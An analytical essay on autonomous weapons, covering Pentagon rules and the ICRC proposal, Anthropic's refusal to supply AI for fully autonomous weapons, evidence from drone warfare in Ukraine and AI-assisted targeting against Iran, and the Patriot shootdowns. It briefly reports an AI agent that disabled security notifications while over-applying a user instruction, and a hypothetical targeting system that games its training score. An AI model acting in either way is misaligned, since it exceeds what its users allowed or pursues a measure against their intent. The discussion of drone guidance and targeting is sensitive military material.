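Rules also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. For four of the ten projects, officials said the requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. For three, they did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the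 division that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample is small, some of the projects are at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo, not from Directive 3000.09. Even so, keeping autonomy within limits depends on officials to set and check those limits, and this is direct evidence that the Pentagon is short of such officials.

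### The Red Cross proposal

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticizes diplomats for talking as if they had to choose between a treaty and nothing. The ICRC's proposal, which it has promoted since 2021, combines bans with limits. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and their use would be limited in duration, area and scale. They could not be used where there are civilians, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The underlying principle, set out in the ICRC's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), is that people must keep control over weapon systems and the use of force.

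Thibeau and the ICRC disagree less about cities than about battlefields without civilians. In cities, Thibeau wants a person to authorise every attack, so the weapon would not choose its own targets and the ICRC's ban would not apply. Elsewhere, Thibeau's test is how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. At a trench line in an empty plain, with soldiers on both sides and no civilians for miles, a commander might therefore be able to order weapons tight. The ICRC would still forbid an autonomous weapon to attack the soldiers, because any of them may be wounded or surrendering when it arrives.

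The Pentagon and the ICRC both want predictable weapons, but the Pentagon's directive has officials decide case by case instead of banning any type of weapon. Horowitz thinks it would be far easier to show that an autonomous weapon can recognise ships and planes than that it can judge whether a person is a lawful target. If he is right, an American review should rarely approve a weapon that targets people, and the two approaches would often reach the same result. A ban protects better against officials rushing or waiving a review, but a review can take account of better software, which might take years under a treaty.

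Galliott and colleagues warn that a total ban would be hard to enforce, because a civilian drone and a weapon can run almost identical software. They expect a ban to drive military programmes into secrecy. This objection applies less to the ICRC's proposal, which would let states develop anti-tank and anti-ship weapons openly. But a drone permitted to hunt only tanks might need little more than new software to hunt soldiers, and inspectors could not see the difference from outside.

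### Amodei's conditions

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), written during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, he said the company would not supply AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

He gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that better software could not remove. He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and said even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" for national defence. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's frontier AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He added that without proper oversight these weapons cannot be trusted to show the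 critical judgement of professional troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today".

This is a refusal until certain conditions are met, not a call for a permanent ban. Amodei had also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, which he would be unlikely to do if he never wanted them in weapons. Before naming the two uses, he wrote that AI can in some cases undermine democratic values and that some uses are beyond what the technology can safely do, but he did not say which description fitted which use. However, everything he then wrote about weapons concerns reliability, judgement and oversight.

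His refusal also covers fewer weapons than it may seem to. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both choosing and attacking targets. That definition excludes a Phalanx gun with a crew ready to stop it. It does include the Harpy, but the Harpy does not run on frontier AI, and the small image-recognition models that Gupta and Reddie found on Ukrainian drones are not frontier AI either. Amodei was judging whether the kind of AI his company makes was reliable enough for such weapons, so his verdict cannot simply be extended to every weapon that picks a target.

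He did not say how much reliability would be enough. The statement contains no error rate or test, and makes no distinction between a warship at sea and a fighter in a street. People who favour limits would say that this distinction matters most, because the same software might be reliable enough at sea long before it was reliable enough in a city.

"Proper oversight" is harder to interpret. If it means that a person must be able to watch the weapon and stop it, then no weapon that takes people out of the loop can qualify, and the condition amounts to a ban. If it means testing, limits set in advance and a commander who answers for the result, a future weapon could qualify. The second reading fits better with Amodei's view that such weapons may prove critical. But Directive 3000.09 was already in force and required testing, limits on time and area, and senior review. Amodei did not mention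 it or explain what it lacked. A Pentagon official could fairly reply that some guardrails did exist, and a critic could answer that they were weak because officials can waive the directive and it never defines "appropriate".

The two conditions could also be met at very different times. AI companies may make their models reliable enough within a few years, but they cannot supply the rules, reviewers or trained commanders.

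### When the battlefield changes

Those who want stricter rules object that limits set in advance are only as reliable as the commander's forecast. The American paper of 2018 itself mentions that a ceasefire could happen after a weapon's release. A drone on a six-hour patrol would keep operating under the same limits if the war stopped in the third hour, or if a column of refugees took the road because the bridge on their usual route had collapsed.

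In "mission command", the military practice on which Hepworth and colleagues base their idea of human command, a commander also monitors the situation after giving the orders. Jamming can make this impossible. A lieutenant who loses radio contact still knows what the attack was for and can call it off if it no longer serves that purpose, but a drone cannot judge this from its target list, map and clock.

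The directive's instruction to stop or ask for help only partly solves this. A drone without a link cannot ask for help, so it must stop, which it will do only if it can detect that something is wrong. It can use a clock to detect that three hours have passed, but it has no sensor that can detect a ceasefire. Limits on area can also fail if an enemy broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals, which can make the drone calculate that it is still inside the permitted zone after it has left.

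The best answer is to keep missions short wherever the situation can change quickly. If a drone reaches its target area in ten minutes and shuts down twenty minutes later, there is little time for a bridge to collapse or a truce to begin. The case for relying on limits set before launch is therefore fairly convincing for short-range drones and missiles. It is less convincing for weapons that patrol for days, except in places such as the deep sea, where little besides the enemy is likely to appear.

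### What limits cost against an enemy without them

People who want fewer restrictions object that limits give an advantage to an enemy who has none. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and requires clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide those guidelines.

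Limits set before launch barely slow the weapon in flight, because a computer can check a map and a clock almost instantly. But they take time to plan, and they rule out some targets. A missile launcher that drives 500 metres past the edge of the permitted area is safe, and an enemy who works out where the edge is will park launchers beyond it. If the limits put one real target in five out of reach, an army would need about 25 per cent more missions to destroy the same number (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). A rich army may be able to afford the extra missions by using cheap drones, but a country close to defeat may not.

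Weapons hold is a much greater military disadvantage, because every attack needs a person's approval and jamming that blocks the request prevents the attack. An enemy indifferent to civilians could release autonomous weapons into the same streets and strike first. Supporters of limits have to argue that losing some fights in cities is better than winning them with a weapon that cannot reliably distinguish fighters from civilians.

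## What the wars in Ukraine and Iran show about the value of autonomy

The four positions depend partly on facts that can be tested in combat, such as how far autonomy overcomes jamming and whether faster targeting wins wars. The war in Ukraine provides most of the evidence about drones, and the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026 provides evidence about targeting software. People chose the targets in the great majority of attacks in both wars, so neither shows clearly how weapons that select their own targets would perform.

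### Jamming, cables and terminal guidance

The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew on dozens of interviews with officers, officials and manufacturers for its report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025). She writes that Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones to disrupt radio over a much wider area. Ukrainian jammers often bring down Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, a drone that drops low to attack may lose its signal behind a hill or a building.

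One answer to jamming is to replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that the drone unreels behind it. Hills do not block the signal, but the cable adds weight and can snag. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026), a former US Army aviation officer, reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine use cables. He writes that some Ukrainian leaders first resisted the cables as low-tech, which let Russia gain an early advantage. A fibre-optic drone from a Ukrainian company and its British partner later won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, with 99.3 points out of 100. The judges scored several things, including ease of use and speed of production, so the result does not measure resistance to jamming alone.

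The other answer is terminal guidance. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), another Washington think tank, both armies had been working more on machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023. Bondar reports that the software can now recognise a target from about a kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. A portable jammer reaches only 200 to 300 metres, so at the old range the pilot may already have lost the link. From a kilometre away, the pilot can lock on and hand over to the software before the jamming begins. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone then crosses the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. The VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, also has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area so that the pilot can take over again on the far side.

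In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, which he said he could not have done without the guidance. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes another attack, near the village of Borysivka, where jamming had brought down two ordinary drones sent against a warehouse in which a Russian drone crew was thought to be hiding. A third team flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance, and locked it onto the warehouse. It lost its link near the ground but still hit the wall. Nobody knows whether the explosion hurt any Russians, though the pilot expected them to move.

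Defenders can respond by making targets harder to see. Euromaidan Press, summarizing a Forbes report from about early 2025, quoted a Ukrainian drone unit commander who had tried terminal guidance a couple of times and called the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background, so locking on was especially difficult in summer. It also had trouble following soldiers in woodland.

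### Where the 70 to 80 per cent figure comes from

In the best-known estimate on this subject, Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation, by which she mainly meant terminal guidance, raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Steckler writes that CSIS "found" this, but Bondar did not measure it in a trial. She relied on several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies who agreed that the figures were correct, and some of the companies she interviewed make guidance systems.

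A similar number was circulating before Bondar's report. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official predicted to Reuters that FPV drones with AI could reach hit rates of around 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. Nover, writing for GZERO Media, names the official as Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a government body that promotes military technology. Developers were also claiming 80 per cent by about early 2025. Bondar's interviewees may have had good data, but if they had all heard the same forecast, their agreement does little to confirm it.

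The success rate without AI is also uncertain. Makarchuk put it at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as low as 10 per cent for new pilots. Bondar's own report gives 10 to 15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions, but 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. Guidance that raises the rate from 15 to 75 per cent makes a drone five times as likely to reach its target, but for a pilot who already succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a rise to 75 per cent is less than a twofold improvement. The commander quoted by Euromaidan Press said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could reach 80 per cent without AI.

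A drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. Bondar notes that the guidance software brings a drone within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank somewhere other than its weak point. By November 2024 the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its guidance software. Its chief operating officer could name three tanks that drones using it had definitely destroyed, along with many strikes on supply targets. He said heavy jamming often made it impossible to confirm strikes by video.

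A convincing test would give guidance modules to a random half of the drones in several units, send all the drones against similar targets and count the hits. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The technology very probably helps, because it solves a problem pilots face every day and both armies keep buying it. The evidence for how much it helps is much weaker.

### What a hit costs

If the estimate is roughly right, guidance saves money even though it makes each drone more expensive:

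cost per hit = price of one drone ÷ share of drones that reach the target

Steckler gives a price of $300 for a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. If a drone costs an illustrative $500, each hit costs about $3,300 without the module, at a 15 per cent hit rate ($500 ÷ 0.15), and about $1,070 with it, at a 75 per cent hit rate ($800 ÷ 0.75).

The saving shrinks as the pilot's hit rate without the module rises. At 40 per cent, a hit without the module costs $1,250. At 50 per cent, it costs $1,000, slightly less than with the module. A $300 module on a $500 drone lowers the cost per hit only if it multiplies the hit rate by more than 1.6 (800 ÷ 500). A cheaper module needs a smaller improvement. Bondar put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported that a complete drone with built-in guidance cost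 $448. At a 75 per cent hit rate, that drone would cost about $600 per hit.

These sums leave out the pilot, who may be the scarcest resource. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. According to Bondar, soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. Autonomous guidance may therefore help most by turning average soldiers into adequate drone pilots. Ukraine still needed pilots in 2025, when it trained more than 50,000 of them.

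A person still picks the target in all these calculations, so the figures do not measure the value of weapons that choose their own targets. Such weapons would help most in attacks where the link fails before the pilot has seen a target, but no comparable estimate exists for those attacks.

### Attacks in which the machine chose

Bondar wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, but one Ukrainian test may already have been an exception. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in "Terminator mode", with no link and no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the victims apparently included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully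 Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, adds that the drones may have been following a programme rather than really selecting their targets.

If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, ten drones made perhaps three hits, which skilled human pilots could match. But nobody has reported how many targets were in the area, and ten drones are too few to establish a hit rate.

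The evidence for a Russian weapon is stronger. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects and choose between them, but no equipment for an operator to control the drones. The drones also flew in groups and appeared to coordinate using visual markings. McAuliffe dates the first V2Us to early 2025 and the versions without outside communications to late that year. The lack of control equipment is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but it does not show how often they found a worthwhile target.

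On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals. Each had a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and the code for the types of target it would attack. They believe an operator sent it to the petrol station and that the software was meant to choose an object there, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

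Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe the three deaths were the first Russia had caused with no human in the loop. McAuliffe calls the attack partially autonomous, because people chose the general target area. The drone might even be semi-autonomous under the American directive, if the tanks at one petrol station count as a "specific target group" that the operator selected. The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians, but they showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones with the Nvidia computers still inside.

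Ukraine's Hornet drones may be the most militarily important case. Nick Brown of the defence analysis company Janes, quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), said that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto the military targets they find. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also sees AI selecting and recognising targets in almost every video that Ukraine's drone forces release of long-range strikes on Russian supplies.

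On that description, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon unless a person confirms each target before the strike, and Brown does not say whether anyone does. Ukraine's stated position is that a human must make any decision to strike, as the Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder noted in November 2025. But Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, and Ukrainian officials have discussed relaxing their ban on drones attacking people without a human decision.

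Groups of drones have also begun to make some decisions together. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) reported that Ukrainian drones had chosen when and how to attack. These groups are still far from the large swarms that some supporters imagine. Steckler found in 2026 that Ukrainian swarms remained immature and under at least one pilot's control, and the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated".

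Both sides can therefore build weapons that choose targets, and have probably used them. Steckler's August 2026 statement that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs a pilot now looks slightly too strong. However, McAuliffe thinks a small percentage of the millions of drones in use have any AI features, and nobody has published a hit rate for the few that choose their own targets.

### How Russia erased Ukraine's early lead

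Ukraine's early lead was mostly in small piloted drones. According to *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026), an article for the US Army War College, Russia recognised their value and acquired its own arsenal, which reduced Ukraine's first-mover advantage. Russia could not at first mass-produce long-range attack drones, so it sought Iranian help and then built its own factories.

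The Molniya shows how Russia managed this with small drones. According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers designed it in garages, outside the official arms industry, working closely with soldiers at the front. The government then paid for expansion and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of mass production. Private drone schools sped up the process by quickly teaching soldiers to use new models and passing the soldiers' experience back to the engineers. Kronshtadt, a Russian company that relied on government contracts, did much worse. It had promoted plans for swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

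Russia also bought much of the technology on the civilian market. CSIS identified 705 AI-related components in Russian drones, and American companies had supplied 57 per cent of the processors. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics, which reached Russia despite sanctions. Russian developers also build AI software by adapting American, French and Chinese models that anyone can download. Horowitz expected commercial technology to spread in much this way.

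Bondar had hoped encryption would protect Ukraine's lead. She reasoned that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks but would find encrypted software far harder to reverse-engineer. Encryption may have protected particular Ukrainian programs, but without breaking into them, Russia could train its own software to recognise vehicles and run it on a commercial computer, as it apparently did in the V2U. Russian specialists have also studied at least one captured Bumblebee.

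Each side has since led at different times. Russia was quicker to adopt fibre-optic cables, while Ukraine's Hornets were hitting Russian supply routes in 2026. Around mid-2024, Ukraine reportedly tested drones that chose their own targets, and Russia fielded the V2U less than a year later. Russia did not necessarily copy Ukraine, because both sides faced the same jamming and could buy the same chips. But if the test took place as described, Ukraine's lead in letting machines choose targets lasted only months.

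### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

In the war with Iran, the American military used a different kind of AI to speed up targeting. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is a decision support system, not a weapon. Steckler reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. According to an official he cites, computer vision had raised the number of targets that Maven's users could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

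If those figures apply to the Iran campaign, American forces could process about 15 times as many targets as they struck. Something else, such as the supply of aircraft and bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting, probably limited the campaign more than software speed did. In that case, making the software faster or removing the people who approve its proposals might have added little.

Steckler judges that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the bombing but did not bring strategic success. He compares the number of targets with the counts of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which were a notoriously poor measure of how the war was going. His conclusion seriously weakens Deptula's claim that the side with the faster kill chain will finish the war sooner, because the United States had a very fast one and did not get the result it wanted.

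It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Steckler does not define success, and nobody can observe how the same war would have gone without Maven. Maven may have worked well in a war whose aims bombing could not achieve. More bombing also creates more chances for error, and by August investigators were examining an air strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The campaign is therefore evidence against the idea that speed alone wins wars, but it is a poor guide to what autonomous drones would do, because people still approved the attacks.

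One cheap American weapon did reach the battlefield quickly. In the summer of 2025, SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS, which was flying in combat less than a year later. LUCAS was reverse-engineered from the Iranian Shahed, so the world's richest military copied a poorer rival's weapon and then used it against Iran.

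### Eight barriers and the failure of Replicator

LUCAS was an exception. Steckler identifies eight barriers that slow the American military's adoption of AI and considers which ones a total war against an equal opponent would remove.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection software for small onboard computers performs about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but might not solve the hardest problems |
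| Cultural inertia | The army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones for a decade, though some units left the drones at home | Commanders would cling to familiar weapons at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to buy drones through the armed services' existing contracts | Purchasing would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the air force from retiring an old surveillance drone | These would be among the first to fall |
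| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer says that drones cost 100 times more to build in the United States, where weapons cannot use Chinese parts | Production would grow, but the worst shortages would remain |
| Testing and evaluation | An uncrewed naval helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Tests would speed up, but commanders would still want some proof of safety |
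| Integration | A warship's captain put off installing AI software during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | This would stay difficult however urgent the war |
| Human oversight | Some aircrews in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Approval would speed up, but people would probably still authorise force |

Only the last barrier is about human approval, and an army that removed that barrier would still lack parts, trained units and software that works in smoke and rain. Steckler also thinks testing and oversight are worth keeping in a modernised form, because soldiers will not use weapons they distrust. Ukraine has cut its approval process for new drones to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told him that if a drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That approach suits a cheap drone with a pilot, but it is riskier for a weapon that chooses targets, because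 the first sign of a fault may be an attack on the wrong people. The Pentagon nonetheless decided in May 2025 to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent.

Several of these barriers affected Replicator, which delivered only hundreds of systems instead of the promised thousands. Most were Switchblades, exploding drones that cost about $100,000 each, while many of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Jamming had also hampered the Switchblade in Ukraine, because its early tests had not prepared it for conditions there.

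Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed bureaucracy for its failure. The programme had no budget of its own, so it relied on money from the armed services, which insisted on their usual contracts. A committee of officers from the services chose the drones, and some of the officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its explosive. Units received the drones without new doctrine for using them. Replicator's failure strongly supports Horowitz's view that adoption capacity matters, but the programme never fielded enough weapons to show whether autonomy works.

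### The sceptics and the revolution

Some researchers doubted that drones had changed war even before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) studied the fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They described air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need support from other forces. They rejected the common claims that drones favour the attacker, help weak states match strong ones, and end close combat.

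The war in Ukraine has supported much of this. By one account, jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach their targets, and drones have not given either side an easy way to attack. Close combat also continues, although robots have taken over some of the most dangerous work. The claim about weak states has held up less well. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit was surviving at the front only because of drone pilots, and Steckler sees drones as an equaliser against a much larger army, though Calcara and colleagues were mostly studying bigger, more expensive drones in far smaller numbers.

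Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argued in 2025 that NATO should not replace its traditional firepower with drones. Ukraine relies on them partly because it is short of shells and soldiers, and Russia has had more practice than anyone at countering them. His argument is about what NATO should buy, so drones could still be extremely valuable to Ukraine. The Hornet strikes are harder to reconcile with his argument, because cheap drones struck at a range where NATO would normally use aircraft or missiles.

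Mandle argues, using evidence that runs to about early 2025, that drones have brought tactical improvements without changing strategic outcomes. Mandle writes that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 per cent of vehicles, and usually hit armoured ones after a mine or missile has already stopped them. Yet the Forbes report credited small drones with about two thirds of all the Russian equipment destroyed. Some of the gap may arise because, when a mine stops a tank and a drone then burns it, one analyst may credit the mine and another the drone. Nearly all the drones in both estimates had pilots.

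Mandle forecast that Russia and Ukraine would need to discuss peace in 2025 and that Russia would probably win at great cost, but Russia had not won by late August 2026. Mandle also wrote that full autonomy and swarms could make drones revolutionary, and that the United States was unlikely to achieve this first. No army has fielded such swarms yet, so the first claim remains untested. The second looks right so far, at least for small drones that choose their own targets.

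People who see a revolution cite more recent fighting. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2026 that Ukraine's drones were helping to push Russian supplies farther from the front and that the war was "not a stalemate". If people do not confirm the Hornets' targets, this is the best evidence so far that machines choosing targets can affect a campaign. It would still be hard to separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of longer range and larger numbers.

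The best case for a strategic effect comes from strikes deep inside Russia. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 28, 2026* (2026) lists Ukraine's long-range strikes among the causes of Russia's budget problems, along with sanctions, the cost of the war and economic mismanagement. Bondar reported in 2025 that one drone model, the Lyutyi, accounted for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It could fly parts of its route autonomously, but it did not need to choose its target, because a refinery does not move. Analysts and intelligence officers had studied the refinery beforehand and planned the mission minute by minute, and an operator usually controlled the final approach.

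## Whether a weapon without supervision does what its state intends

Supporters and critics of autonomous weapons both need to know how reliably the weapons attack the targets their state intends. A drone that blows up a parked bus gives its army no advantage and violates the values its government claims to defend. The war in Ukraine has not yet produced public data on reliability, so most of the evidence comes from older air-defence systems and general AI research. Some well-documented human mistakes provide a comparison.

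### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is misrecognition. The software compares sensor data with patterns from its training and misclassifies an object, for example labelling a tractor as a tank. No recognition software avoids this completely, but engineers can measure how often it happens under conditions they choose.

A weapon can also meet conditions unlike those of its training. Engineers call software "brittle" if its performance drops sharply in unfamiliar surroundings. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025), changes that a person would consider irrelevant can cause such a drop. For example, software that learned to recognise vehicles in forests might misidentify them in a desert. Testing can also create the problem. If developers train a weapon on pictures from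 many climates but test it only in temperate parts of Europe, and adjust the software whenever a test reveals a fault, they gradually fit it to Europe. It may then do badly in the tropics despite having trained on tropical pictures. Both examples are scenarios from a paper that argues for regulation, rather than measurements of a fielded weapon.

Deception differs from ordinary misrecognition because the enemy chooses what the sensor sees. Once an army finds a pattern that fools the software, it will use it everywhere, so the average error rate from a peacetime test may be a poor guide to the rate in war. Decoy tanks mostly waste drones, but disguising real tanks as civilian lorries is worse, because programmers who retrain the software to attack the disguised tanks also make it more likely to attack real lorries.

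Finally, the software may work exactly as built and still pursue a badly stated goal. Suppose programmers score a drone's software on how many tanks it hits in simulation. Abandoned tanks are the easiest to hit because they don't move, so the software may come to favour them. Better image recognition would only help it hit them more accurately.

Instructions can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an AI agent whose user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied the instruction to security notifications too and disabled them. A commander's order to a weapon could be just as ambiguous.

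### Why rare targets lead to so many mistaken attacks

Target-recognition software can classify nearly every object correctly and still direct most attacks at the wrong objects. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of targets and 1 per cent of everything else. If it examines 20,000 objects in a city and 100 of them are targets, it will flag 95 targets and 199 of the other 19,900 objects. If drones attack everything it flags, only 95 of their 294 attacks, or about 32 per cent, will hit real targets.

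Now put the same software in a stretch of open sea that most neutral ships have left. Of 200 vessels, 100 are enemy warships. The software flags 95 of the warships and one of the other vessels, so about 99 per cent of the attacks hit real targets. In general, if *p* is the proportion of objects that are targets:

share of attacks that hit real targets = 0.95*p* ÷ (0.95*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

In the city, finding more of the targets hardly raises the share of attacks that hit real ones. Even if the software found all 100 targets, that share would be only 33 per cent. For it to reach 99 per cent, the software could wrongly flag only about one ordinary object in 20,000, instead of one in 100.

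Engineers can reduce false flags by raising the score at which the software attacks, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose that at a stricter setting the software finds only 60 of the 100 targets and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other objects, or about 20. The army now makes over a third fewer successful attacks than before, and a quarter of its attacks still hit objects that aren't targets.

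This example probably understates the difference between sea and city, because it uses the same error rates for both. Few things look like a warship, and the sea around it is fairly plain. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, contrasts the sky with a street full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and fighters trying to blend in. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat on the ground.

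The proportion of targets can also change within one place. On an ordinary day in a busy strait, nearly every vessel is a merchant ship, so for a weapon that hunts warships, the proportion of targets is more like that in the city. A commander can raise the proportion by sending drones only to a road where reconnaissance has just found a tank column, but it falls again when the column drives away.

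The arithmetic also gives every mistake the same weight, even though attacking a wreck wastes a drone and attacking a bus may kill thirty people. A state would therefore need to know what its weapon hits by mistake as well as how often.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries had done their main job well. In 30 days, they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

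Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. The rate per observation was lower still, since the board estimated that some 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. But *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts only 11 Patriot engagements, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The share was so high because few real targets appeared. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s.

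The two shootdowns had several causes. A Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules allowed a battery to defend itself against such missiles. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries also had poor connections to other radars and headquarters that might have corrected their mistakes.

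After the first shootdown, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at whatever the system has classified as a threat, so the order launched an interceptor at the false track, which the officer had not intended. The interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead.

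Engineers had also adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American missile defence system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake, while the Patriot operated in much more crowded airspace. A government would also accept a high risk of error in a nuclear war.

The crews could have intervened, so these weapons had some supervision, but Hawley argues that people are very bad at this kind of supervision. The army had trained its crews to trust the system, and it is hard to stay alert while watching a machine that is nearly always right. An American general described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. If so, a state that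 keeps a person on the loop may gain much less control than it expects.

The mistakes also weakened missile defence. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to ask, so the order effectively made the Patriot unusable for the rest of the war. As it happened, Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop. Against an enemy with more missiles, the loss of trust could have led to far more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

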